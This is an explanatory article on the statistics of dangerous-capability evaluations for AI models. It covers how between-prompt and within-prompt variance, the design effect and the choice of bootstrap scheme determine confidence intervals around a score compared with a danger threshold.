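# How many prompts a capability evaluation needs when each prompt is sampled repeatedly

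## Prompts, attempts and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would make serious harm easier, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit or planning laboratory work on a pathogen. AI developers and government institutes run these tests before a model's release to help decide which safeguards it needs. In many of these tests, evaluators write a limited set of tasks, give each one to the model several times, mark each result as a success or a failure, and report the share of successes. That share is an estimate, and anyone comparing it with a danger threshold needs to know how far off it could be. The size of the error usually depends more on the number of different tasks than on the number of attempts at each one, which is easy to miss because the total number of attempts is the larger and more impressive figure.

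### The table of results

Call each task or question a prompt, and each sampled run of the model on it an attempt. With n prompts and m attempts per prompt, the results fill a table of n rows and m columns, with a 1 for every success and a 0 for every failure. A miniature with n = 4 and m = 5 might look like this:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Share of successes |
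|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Prompt C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Prompt D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The last column estimates the per-prompt success rate, the probability that the model succeeds on that prompt in one attempt. The estimates are rough because each uses only five attempts. The evaluation's score is the average of the column, here 40%.

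Prompts C and D have mixed rows because a model's output is partly random. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the attempt, for example by leading the model to a different guess about where a bug is. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

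Results from repeated attempts at the same prompt vary much more in some evaluations than in others. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems, using a low temperature for nearly all the models. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result all five times. Anthropic, by contrast, reported "high answer-to-answer variance" in 2025 when it repeatedly asked two of its Claude models a set of questions about unusual biological knowledge. Some of the variation may come from grading rather than from the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that the online judge that graded the programs could time out on one submission and accept an identical one.

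Evaluators could remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always outputs the most likely token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting, because it can change the score itself. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions with success rates spread evenly between one third and one, for an average of 67%. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on questions with a rate above one half and always fails the rest, which raises the score to 75%. If the danger threshold were 70%, the model would be below it at the original temperature and above it at temperature zero.

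### Capability thresholds

That danger line is the capability threshold, T, the score above which evaluators take an evaluation to show that a dangerous capability may be present. It starts as a claim about harm. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to settle, in order, which decision the test will inform, who might do harm and by what route, which capabilities matter most along that route, and the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. Evaluators can set that level by judging what risk is unacceptable or by comparing the capability with what attackers can already do.

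If the test misses a capability, a developer may release a dangerous model. If the test is too strict, it needlessly restricts a useful model and people stop trusting the test. Gekker and colleagues also want thresholds to be easy to resolve, so that experts who see the results agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. It is hard for experts to agree when they cannot say how uncertain the score is.

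Google DeepMind typically uses capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks the capability for serious misuse and so needs no special mitigations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) maps each capability threshold to a measurable score so that this argument can be made. If a model has the capability, the options include tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and limiting access to vetted users.

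Developers sometimes apply stricter safeguards before they have proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 records that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its "ASL-3" threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model under ASL-3 safeguards. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and decides whether a model has reached the company's "High" threshold, so the score alone does not determine the outcome. OpenAI reported that the group had found its o3 and o4-mini models below that threshold.

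Anthropic published a numerical threshold in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. The test set holds 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, and each problem would take a person an estimated hour or more to fix. The threshold is a pass rate above 50%, averaged over 10 attempts. Crossing it would count as evidence that the model can carry out software tasks of two to eight hours on its own, a checkpoint by which Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security measures in place or nearly so. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 problems (47%), and Anthropic judged it to be just below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 had earlier averaged 16.6 problems (about 40%) on a 42-problem version of the set.

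A score can fall even closer to its threshold. For a suite of AI research tasks in the same card, Anthropic had decided that any score under 0.6 would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, and Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 18 of its staff to conclude that the model lacked this ability.

Companies also revise their thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had reworded two of its thresholds and that its clearest evaluations had stopped registering gains in capability. The same statistical question applies to new test sets with new values of T.

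### Standard error, interval, coverage and bootstrap

The simplest case is an evaluation with one attempt per prompt. Suppose the model succeeds on 40 of 100 prompts. With a different 100 prompts of the same kind, the score might have been 37% or 46%. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies, and is defined as the standard deviation of the score over imagined repeats of the whole evaluation. For success-or-failure results in this case, Miller gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of prompts. Here that is √(0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

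A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, because averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The half-width here is 9.6 points, so the interval runs from 30.4% to 49.6%.

The "95%" in a 95% interval describes the method used to compute it. Suppose evaluators repeated the evaluation 1,000 times, with fresh prompts each time, and computed an interval from each run. The method's coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 950 in 1,000 for a sound 95% method. If an analyst's intervals are half as wide as they should be, they contain the true value only about two thirds of the time. The analyst can detect this error by checking coverage, but not by looking at a single interval.

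The bootstrap estimates a standard error or an interval by resampling the observed outcomes. The analyst draws 100 outcomes at random from the original 100, returning each one before drawing the next. Some outcomes come up two or three times and others never, so the new score differs a little from 40%. Over many repetitions, the spread of the new scores approximates the spread that fresh prompts would have produced. The middle 95% of the new scores runs from roughly 30% to 50%, close to the formula's interval. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to the pass/fail outcomes of AI agents, with 10,000 redraws for each combination of model and benchmark. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many prompts, and keeps it for more complicated designs. Several attempts per prompt complicate the bootstrap, because the analyst must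 choose whether to redraw prompts, attempts or both.

### What the score is an estimate of

The imagined repeats above used fresh prompts each time. An analyst could just as well imagine running the same 100 prompts again. The two thought experiments have different true values at their centre:

- The **fixed-set score** is the model's true average success rate on exactly the prompts in the set. With endless attempts at each prompt, evaluators would know it exactly.
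- The **population score** is the model's true average success rate over all prompts of the kind from which the evaluators drew the set. Endless attempts at the same 100 prompts would still leave it uncertain, because another 100 might have been easier or harder.

The US standards agency NIST draws the same distinction in its February 2026 statistical guidance, under the names "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". NIST's announcement of the guidance, *New Report*, shows that the choice between them can change a conclusion. Two models may differ significantly in their scores on the fixed set of questions when the same data are not enough to tell which is better on the wider population.

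A threshold judgement normally concerns the population score. An attacker will not use the evaluators' 100 prompts, so the developer wants to know how the model would do on tasks like them, and the prompts matter only as a sample of those tasks. The same is true of most testing. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, says that "we almost never care about those particular items".

A fixed-set score is the right target when the listed items are the only ones of interest. Gekker and colleagues mention a threshold defined as the number of vulnerabilities a model finds from a given list. If that list holds every known weakness in one particular system, and the concern is about that system, there is no wider population to generalize to.

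Anthropic's software threshold can be read as a score on a fixed set of problems or as a claim about a population of tasks. Its wording, a pass rate above 50% "on these 45 problems", supports the first reading. But Anthropic says the test is meant to find out whether the model can reliably complete most tasks that would take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours, which supports the second. The second reading seems to be the one that matters for safety, because security doesn't depend on whether a model can fix 45 old bugs in open-source Python projects.

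A fair objection to the population reading is that evaluators rarely draw prompts at random from a population. Miller's population is openly hypothetical. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a programming website, so they call the population reading of their data "an idealisation" and report both kinds of interval. No interval can correct for an unrepresentative choice of prompts, but the fixed-set interval is still not a good substitute, because it also leaves out the chance variation in which prompts are selected.

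### A running example

The example from here on is invented, but its numbers are realistic. Evaluators give a model n = 100 prompts with m = 10 attempts at each. The model succeeds in 400 of the 1,000 attempts, a score of 40%. The threshold is T = 45%.

Two variances describe how the successes are spread over the table. The between-prompt variance, σ_b² = 0.16, measures how much success rates differ between prompts. The outcome of a single attempt on a prompt with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), and the within-prompt variance, σ_w² = 0.08, is the average of this over all prompts. Both values would result if, for example, the model always succeeded on 24 of the prompts, always failed on 44, and had an even chance on the other 32. Only the 32 even-chance prompts would contribute to the within-prompt variance. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the average over all 100 prompts is 0.32 × 0.25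 = 0.08.

Three analysts now receive this table and each attaches a 95% interval to the 40%. They agree on every cell of the data.

| What the analyst does | Half-width, in percentage points | Interval | Position of T = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 100 prompts fixed and counts only the luck of the attempts | about 1.75 | 38.2% to 41.8% | above the interval |
| Treats all 1,000 attempts as independent evidence | about 3.0 | 37.0% to 43.0% | above the interval |
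| Treats the 100 prompts as a sample from a population | about 8.0 | 32.0% to 48.0% | inside the interval |

Two of the analysts would report that the model is below the threshold, and the one who treated the prompts as a sample would report that the result is inconclusive. The 1.75-point interval is correct for the fixed-set score and the 8.0-point interval for the population score. The 3.0-point interval is correct for neither, and it would cover the population score only about 54% of the time.

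Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. When they pooled all attempts as if independent, the interval for a typical model was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

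## How variation between prompts and between attempts combines

The half-widths of 1.75, 3.0 and 8.0 points in the running example follow from two rules about variance. The variances of independent sources of error add, and averaging several independent results divides the variance by their number. The half-widths differ only because the analysts made different assumptions about what is independent.

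### The variance of the score

The result of a single attempt at a randomly drawn prompt varies for two reasons. Prompts differ in their success rate p, which contributes the between-prompt variance, σ_b². The model then succeeds with probability p, which contributes a variance of p(1 − p), or σ_w² on average over all prompts. By the law of total variance, the two parts add, so the result has variance σ_b² + σ_w². For success-or-failure results, this total always equals s(1 − s), where s is the population score. In the example, 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24 = 0.4 × 0.6.

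Now let the model make m attempts at the same prompt. All of them share the same p, so averaging them does nothing to σ_b². The luck of each attempt is independent, so its part shrinks to σ_w²/m. One row of the results table therefore has an average with variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m. The score is the average of n such rows, and if the prompts are independent draws, its variance is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / n for the population score.

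(Prompts that share a source, such as several questions about one document, are not independent draws and need a further correction.)

For the fixed-set score, every imagined repeat uses the same n prompts. Differences between prompts then cause no variation from one repeat to the next, which leaves

σ_w² / (nm) for the fixed-set score.

With 100 prompts and 10 attempts each, the population formula gives a variance of (0.16 + 0.008)/100 = 0.00168. The standard error is the square root of this, 4.1 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the half-width of 8.0 points. The fixed-set formula gives a variance of 0.08/1,000 = 0.00008 and a half-width of 1.75 points.

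The number of prompts, n, divides both terms of the population formula, while the number of attempts per prompt, m, divides only the smaller one. At m = 10, that smaller term is already just 0.008, compared with 0.16 for the other. Unlimited attempts would eliminate it but reduce the half-width only from 8.0 to 7.8 points.

### What the attempts are worth

The analyst who pools all 1,000 attempts uses the variance of 1,000 independent results, 0.24/1,000 = 0.00024, and gets a half-width of 3.0 points. Attempts at the same prompt are correlated, however, because an easy prompt raises the chance of success for all of them. The intraclass correlation measures how strongly:

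ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

The ratio ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly drawn prompt. Both attempts succeed with probability p², and the average of p² over prompts exceeds s² by σ_b². So σ_b² is the covariance of the two attempts, and dividing it by the variance of a single attempt gives ρ. In the example, ρ = 0.16/0.24 = 2/3.

Dividing the correct variance by the pooled one shows how far off the pooled one is. The n cancels, and what remains is (mσ_b² + σ_w²)/(σ_b² + σ_w²), which simplifies to

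1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Here it is 1 + 9 × 2/3 = 7, so the pooled variance is too small by a factor of 7 and the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of √7, or about 2.6.

The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts, each on a different prompt, that would give the same precision. It equals nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is 1,000/7, or about 143, in the example. The denominator equals mρ + (1 − ρ), which is at least mρ, so the effective sample size can never exceed nm/(mρ) = n/ρ. For 100 prompts with ρ = 2/3, that limit is 150, regardless of the number of attempts per prompt.

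| Attempts per prompt (n = 100) | Half-width, population score | Half-width, fixed-set score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 120 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 136 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 143 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 149 |
| unlimited | 7.8 | 0 | 150 |

A second attempt at each prompt improves precision as much as adding 20 new prompts would. The next eight attempts together are equivalent to about 23 more prompts, and all attempts after the tenth are equivalent to at most 7.

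The same arithmetic applies when a language model grades each item several times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge each item ten times. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, even among items with the same true label. Ten verdicts on an item were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For one of the less correlated models, they calculated that doubling the verdicts to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

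### Evenly spread difficulty, and the temptation to lower the temperature

In the running example, the model always solves or always fails many of the prompts. Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3 and repetition helps much more than in the running example. Compared with one attempt per prompt, two attempts cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. Repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Miller's rule is to increase m until σ_w²/m is much smaller than σ_b².

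Miller warns that lowering the temperature to reduce within-prompt variance can turn it into between-prompt variance, and may also change the score. If the prompts in the even-spread case are true/false questions, temperature zero pushes every success rate to 0 or 1. The within-prompt variance falls to zero, but the between-prompt variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, so an evaluator who makes one attempt per prompt gains nothing. An evaluator who planned many attempts per prompt is much worse off, because the smallest variance that repetition could reach has tripled.

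This happens whenever the average score s stays the same, since the two variances must add up to s(1 − s). The result can be worse when the average score also changes. In Miller's other example, setting the temperature to zero raises the score from 67% to 75% and increases the between-prompt variance about fivefold.

Evaluators can remove the within-prompt term when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token. They can use the probability the model assigns to the correct token as the success rate for that prompt, which gives the precision of unlimited attempts from a single one. This does not work for tasks where the model reasons at length or uses tools, so it is unsuitable for much of dangerous-capability testing.

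### Estimating the two variances from a pilot

A pilot with at least two attempts per prompt is enough to estimate both σ_b² and σ_w². Let p̂ be the share of a prompt's m attempts that succeed. The obvious estimate of that prompt's within-prompt variance, p̂(1 − p̂), is too low on average. Because p̂ varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/m, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) is only (1 − 1/m) times p(1 − p). Multiplying by m/(m − 1) corrects this. With two attempts, the correction doubles the estimate. The pilot needs at least two attempts per prompt because with only one, p̂ is always 0 or 1, so p̂(1 − p̂) is always zero.

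The estimation then has three steps:

1. Compute p̂(1 − p̂) × m/(m − 1) for each prompt and average over the prompts. This estimates σ_w².
2. Compute the variance of the n shares: add up their squared deviations from the score and divide by n − 1. Call the result V. It estimates σ_b² + σ_w²/m, because the shares differ partly through luck.
3. Subtract the estimate of σ_w², divided by m, from V. This estimates σ_b².

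In the miniature table with four prompts and five attempts, the shares were 100%, 0%, 40% and 20%. The values of p̂(1 − p̂) are 0, 0, 0.24 and 0.16, with an average of 0.10, and multiplying by 5/4 gives σ_w² ≈ 0.125. V is 0.56/3 ≈ 0.187. Subtracting 0.125/5 = 0.025 leaves σ_b² ≈ 0.162, and so ρ ≈ 0.56. (Four prompts are far too few for a usable estimate, but the steps are the same for 400.)

Evaluators can compute the standard error of the population score, √(V/n), from the per-prompt shares alone, without steps 1 and 3. This works even with one attempt per prompt. They need the separate variances to compute the fixed-set interval and to decide whether more attempts are worthwhile.

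Leaving out the subtraction in step 3 makes the prompts look more different than they are. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) leave it out in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, where they use V itself as the estimate of σ_b². They ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tool use. For GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level, their estimate of ρ fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. They attribute the fall to the variance between questions being overestimated when there are few attempts, and conclude that such tasks need about 32 attempts before the estimate settles. Applying the subtraction to their published figures gives roughly 0.20 at two attempts, 0.27 at four and 0.30 at 64, so most of the slow convergence seems to come from the formula.

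Adding prompts does not remove this error, because every prompt contributes the same bias. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested the correction on a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 real answers per problem as the truth. The uncorrected estimate of the between-prompt variance of the difference between two models was still off by about 70% with five attempts at each of 2,000 resampled problems.

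The subtraction can also give a negative estimate of σ_b², although a variance cannot be negative. This happens by chance when the prompts differ little and the pilot is small. Evaluators usually set the estimate to zero, but this doesn't show that ρ is zero and the attempts can be pooled, because such a small pilot cannot rule out a substantial σ_b². They should still compute the interval from √(V/n). For planning, they can add prompts to the pilot or assume ρ = 1, which counts each prompt as one observation and errs toward using too many prompts.

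A small pilot gives a rough estimate of ρ. Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ from two or three attempts per problem on half of their programming problems and compared it with the value from the other half. The estimates were off by 0.09 to 0.11 on average. Using all five attempts on both halves still left an average error of 0.08, so most of the error came from having only about 50 problems in each half. Their estimate of σ_b² was positive for all 16 models, and in random subsets of 30 problems it was zero or negative in only 0.6% of draws.

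### How much repetition bought on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues designed their study to measure the most that repeated attempts can improve precision. Going from one attempt per prompt to unlimited attempts divides the variance of the population score by 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which equals 1/ρ. In the running example the factor is 1.5, so repetition can narrow the interval by at most 18%, from 9.6 points to 7.8.

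The 16 models came from five providers, and the problems came from LeetCode, a programming-practice website. Each model attempted each problem five times with detailed instructions and five times with minimal ones. The study excluded one problem because a provider returned no responses to it, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged attempts. The pooled figures exclude two models that ran with inconsistent settings.

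Across the other 14 models, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Unlimited attempts could therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the median model, 23% for the model that varied most between attempts, and about 2% for the model with ρ = 0.95. Changing the instructions changed these limits very little.

The design effect explains the errors in this study's pooled intervals. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, while the correct interval was 18.2 points wide for the population score and 4.1 for the fixed-set score. Pooled intervals were too narrow for the population score by a median factor of 2.05, close to the 1.99 that the design effect predicts from the median ρ. In simulations matched to three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the population score only 60% to 72% of the time.

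Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting ρ, but they also give the pooled formula for computing a confidence interval. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, with 53 questions and 64 attempts at each, that formula would give a half-width of 1.4 points. The interval they report is about six times as wide, with a half-width of 8.7 points, which matches a calculation from the 53 per-question averages.

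Three features of the LeetCode study limit how well its numbers apply to other evaluations. It used a temperature of 0.3, lower than the 0.6 to 1.0 that Zhou and colleagues describe as common when evaluators sample many attempts, and a higher temperature usually means more variation within prompts. A given model also reliably solved or reliably failed most of the problems. Repeated sampling would help more on a benchmark with more problems that a model solves only some of the time. Finally, the study covers programs written in a single response, whereas agents that take many steps have more opportunities to diverge between attempts.

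The agent results of Mustahsan and colleagues partly support this. On the two easier levels of GAIA, ρ was between 0.56 and 0.77, similar to its values on the programming problems. On the hardest level, it was 0.63 for GPT-5 but 0.30 for GPT-4o, which solved only 6.6% of the tasks. With ρ at 0.30, repetition could narrow the interval by up to 45%. But that level has just 26 questions, and after 64 attempts at each, the interval for GPT-4o still ran from 1.0% to 12.2%.

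### When attempt noise dominates

Wang seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Zhou and colleagues. His main finding, from more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that variation between attempts ("prediction noise") is usually larger than variation between prompts ("data noise"). When it is, averaging over repeated attempts can make an evaluation several times more sensitive.

Wang's result differs because he measures the gap between two models' scores on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the variation in difficulty. The random variation between attempts remains, because it is independent for each model.

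The accompanying results page, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives both kinds of figure for SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software bug reports, with 500 problems and 150 models:

| Standard error on SWE-bench Verified, in points | One attempt per problem | Part due to the choice of problems |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Difference between two models | 1.9 | 0.22 |

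The second column shows the standard error that would remain with unlimited attempts. Repetition could shrink the standard error of a difference to almost a tenth of its size, but would reduce the standard error of a single score only from 2.2 to 1.8 points. Dividing the square of 1.8 by the square of 2.2 gives ρ ≈ 0.67. This is practically the value in the running example and is within the range that Zhou and colleagues found, so the two studies agree about single scores.

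Wang's case for heavy repetition applies when a developer asks whether a new model is more capable than the last one, because comparing two models on the same prompts can cancel the difficulty of those prompts. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models tested separately must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many attempts lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. The argument does not apply to a threshold judgement, which compares one model's score with a fixed number, T, because there is no second model to cancel the difficulty of the prompts.

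For a single model, attempt noise is the larger part when σ_w² exceeds σ_b², that is, when ρ is below one half. This requires many prompts of middling difficulty, as in Miller's even spread, or success rates that are all similar, as when a weak model has a small chance on every task. In Wang's model of question difficulty, ρ is exactly one half. It assumes that per-prompt success rates follow a Beta(s, 1 − s) distribution, which is concentrated near 0 and 1 and makes both variances s(1 − s)/2. With a score of 40%, both would be 0.12, and the half-width for 100 prompts and 10 attempts would be 7.1 points instead of 8.0.

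Temperature also trades one kind of noise for the other, as Miller's example predicts. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise dominated the comparisons at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise dominated at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same.

If evaluators run the whole evaluation several times and report how much the scores vary, they are also measuring only attempt noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on this method. In the running example, the scores of the ten runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and further runs would not reveal the 4-point standard error that comes from the choice of prompts. The method is also an inefficient way to measure attempt noise. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, its estimate had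 about 500 times the variance of one calculated from the individual questions.

### When attempts are not independent

All these formulas assume that attempts at the same prompt are independent. Caching breaks this assumption if the provider stores the first answer to a prompt and returns it for later requests, because ten attempts are then one attempt copied ten times. The estimate of σ_w² falls to zero, and so does the half-width of the fixed-set interval, which should be 5.5 points, the value for a single attempt per prompt. The population interval remains valid because √(V/n) uses only the differences between prompts. Its half-width would be about 9.6 points, which is correct for one attempt per prompt.

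Faulty settings can have a similar but milder effect. Wang noticed that Llama models running on vLLM, a program for serving language models, gave more repetitive answers than expected, and thought the likely cause was a configuration error.

A change in the served model is harder to deal with, because it affects many prompts at once. Suppose the provider updates the model after the fifth of ten passes through the prompts. The score then mixes two models' scores, and √(V/n) does not reflect the shift. If the evaluators instead finish all ten attempts at each prompt before starting the next, the early prompts run on the old model and the later ones on the new, so the change looks like a difference in difficulty. Outages can also affect many prompts at once. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any attempt that ran past 120 seconds as a failure, so a slow hour at a search provider could have lowered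 the results on many questions together.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing the pass rates of the first through fifth attempts. The largest gap was 0.8 points with the detailed instructions and 1.4 with the minimal ones, no more than chance would produce. They point out that this check is weak. All their requests went through batch services that process them in an unknown order, so the "first" attempt may not have come first. The check would also miss a cached answer returned all five times, since that would leave no gap. Such caching would have produced a ρ close to 1, and only one model, Qwen-Turbo, came near that. To test the assumption properly, they recommend recording the time of every request or interleaving the attempts at different prompts.

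## Which level the bootstrap should resample

The bootstrap estimates by simulation what the variance formulas give directly. A replicate is a score recomputed from redrawn data. In the running example, the half-width is 1.7, 3.0, 8.0 or 8.2 points, depending on how the analyst redraws the prompts and attempts.

### Four ways to make a replicate

| Scheme | Steps for one replicate | Score it addresses |
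|---|---|---|
| (a) Pooled | Put all nm outcomes in one pool. Draw nm of them with replacement and average. | Neither |
| (b) Attempts only | Keep every prompt. For each one, draw m outcomes with replacement from its own m. Average them all. | Fixed-set score |
| (c) Whole prompts | Draw n prompts with replacement. Keep all m outcomes of each drawn prompt and average. | Population score |
| (d) Two-stage | Draw n prompts with replacement. For each drawn prompt, draw m outcomes with replacement from its own m. Average them all. | Population score, with some attempt noise counted twice |

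A table of four prompts and three attempts is small enough to work by hand:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Prompt D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/3 |

The score is 6/12, or 50%. Suppose we resample whole prompts and draw B, D, B and A. These have 2, 0, 2 and 3 successes, so the replicate is 7/12, or 58%. The two-stage scheme would also redraw the attempts within those four prompts. A and D cannot change, but the two copies of B might get 3 and 2 successes, making the replicate 8/12, or 67%. Resampling only attempts uses each prompt once, so only B and C can vary. Pooled resampling ignores which prompt each outcome came from and draws twelve outcomes from a pool of six successes and six failures.

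### The variance that each scheme reproduces

Each of the four schemes has an exact formula for the variance of its replicates. Let s be the observed score, W the average of p̂(1 − p̂) over the prompts, and V the variance of the n shares with divisor n − 1, as before. In the small table, W = 1/9 and V = 5/27.

- With pooled resampling, every draw is a success with probability s, so the average of nm draws has variance s(1 − s)/(nm).
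- When the analyst resamples only attempts, a redrawn outcome from a prompt with share p̂ has variance p̂(1 − p̂). Averaging over m attempts and n prompts gives W/(nm).
- When the analyst resamples whole prompts, a replicate is the average of n independent draws from the n observed shares. One draw has variance V(n − 1)/n, because the divisor is now n, and the average has variance V(n − 1)/n².
- Two-stage resampling has both sources of variation, and by the law of total variance they add: V(n − 1)/n² + W/(nm).

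W is on average (m − 1)/m times σ_w², and V is on average σ_b² + σ_w²/m. Substituting these gives the third column below.

| Scheme | Variance of the replicates | Average value of that variance | Standard error in the small table | Half-width in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pooled | s(1 − s)/(nm) | about (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(nm) | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| (b) Attempts only | W/(nm) | σ_w²/(nm) × (m − 1)/m | 9.6 | 1.7 |
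| (c) Whole prompts | V(n − 1)/n² | (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/n × (n − 1)/n | 18.6 | 8.0 |
| (d) Two-stage | sum of (b) and (c) | sum of (b) and (c) | 21.0 | 8.2 |

For the small table, the unbiased formulas give a standard error of 11.8 points for the fixed-set score and 21.5 for the population score. Resampling whole prompts gives less than 21.5 because it multiplies the variance by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of prompts, and this factor is 3/4 with four prompts. With 100 prompts, the interval is only 0.5% too narrow, and multiplying its half-width by √(n/(n − 1)) corrects this.

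### What resampling only the attempts leaves out

If an analyst resamples only attempts, every replicate contains the same prompts, so the interval doesn't reflect how the score would vary with a different set of prompts. This is appropriate for the fixed-set score, but the interval is still too narrow. With m attempts per prompt, the bootstrap variance is on average (m − 1)/m times the correct value, which makes the interval about 5% too narrow with ten attempts and 29% too narrow with two. With one attempt, each prompt has only one outcome to redraw, so every replicate equals the original score and the interval has zero width. With two or more, multiplying the half-width by √(m/(m − 1)) corrects the error on average.

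Under this scheme, prompts with only successes or only failures add nothing to the variance, which is correct only if the model's true success rate on them is exactly 0 or 1. A model with a 95% success rate on a prompt succeeds in all ten attempts about 60% of the time, and every bootstrap resample of those attempts then contains only successes. The correction factor compensates for this across many prompts by scaling up the variance from those with mixed results, so the estimate depends on how many such prompts there are. For the most consistent model that Zhou and colleagues tested, only five of the 99 programming problems had mixed results. In data simulated to resemble that model, 95% intervals from resampling attempts contained the fixed-set score 86% of the time, and intervals from the corrected formula contained it only 91% of the time.

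OpenAI has resampled attempts to compute confidence intervals for pass rates in its system cards. These intervals are badly misleading if read as intervals for the population score, because they omit the variance between prompts, which is the larger of the two variances when ρ is above one half.

### Whole prompts or both levels

Two-stage resampling, which redraws both prompts and attempts, seems more complete because chance determines both which prompts are in the set and how each attempt turns out. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* recommends imitating the process that generated the data as closely as possible. Its example is a trial in which researchers pick hospitals, then patients, then take repeated measurements. It also notes arguments for redrawing only the top level, a method known as the cluster bootstrap.

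The trouble with two-stage resampling is that the observed shares are not the true success rates. They already contain the luck of the attempts, which is why V estimates σ_b² + σ_w²/m and not σ_b² alone. Drawing whole prompts therefore reproduces both kinds of variation. Redrawing the attempts as well adds a second helping of attempt noise, and the bracket in the variance formula becomes

σ_b² + σ_w²/m + σ_w²(m − 1)/m².

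In the running example, the last term is 0.08 × 9/100 = 0.0072, compared with 0.168 for the rest, so the interval is about 2% too wide. With two attempts per prompt, the term is 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the rest, and the interval is about 5% too wide. With one attempt, the term is zero and the two schemes are identical.

The error grows as ρ falls. At ρ = 0.30, the value that Mustahsan and colleagues found for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA tasks, the interval would be 12% too wide with five attempts per prompt. If all prompts had the same success rate, the interval could be as much as 41% too wide with many attempts per prompt, because all the noise would come from the attempts and the scheme would count almost all of it twice. Some software for clustered medical trials corrects for this by pulling the group averages toward the overall average before the second stage.

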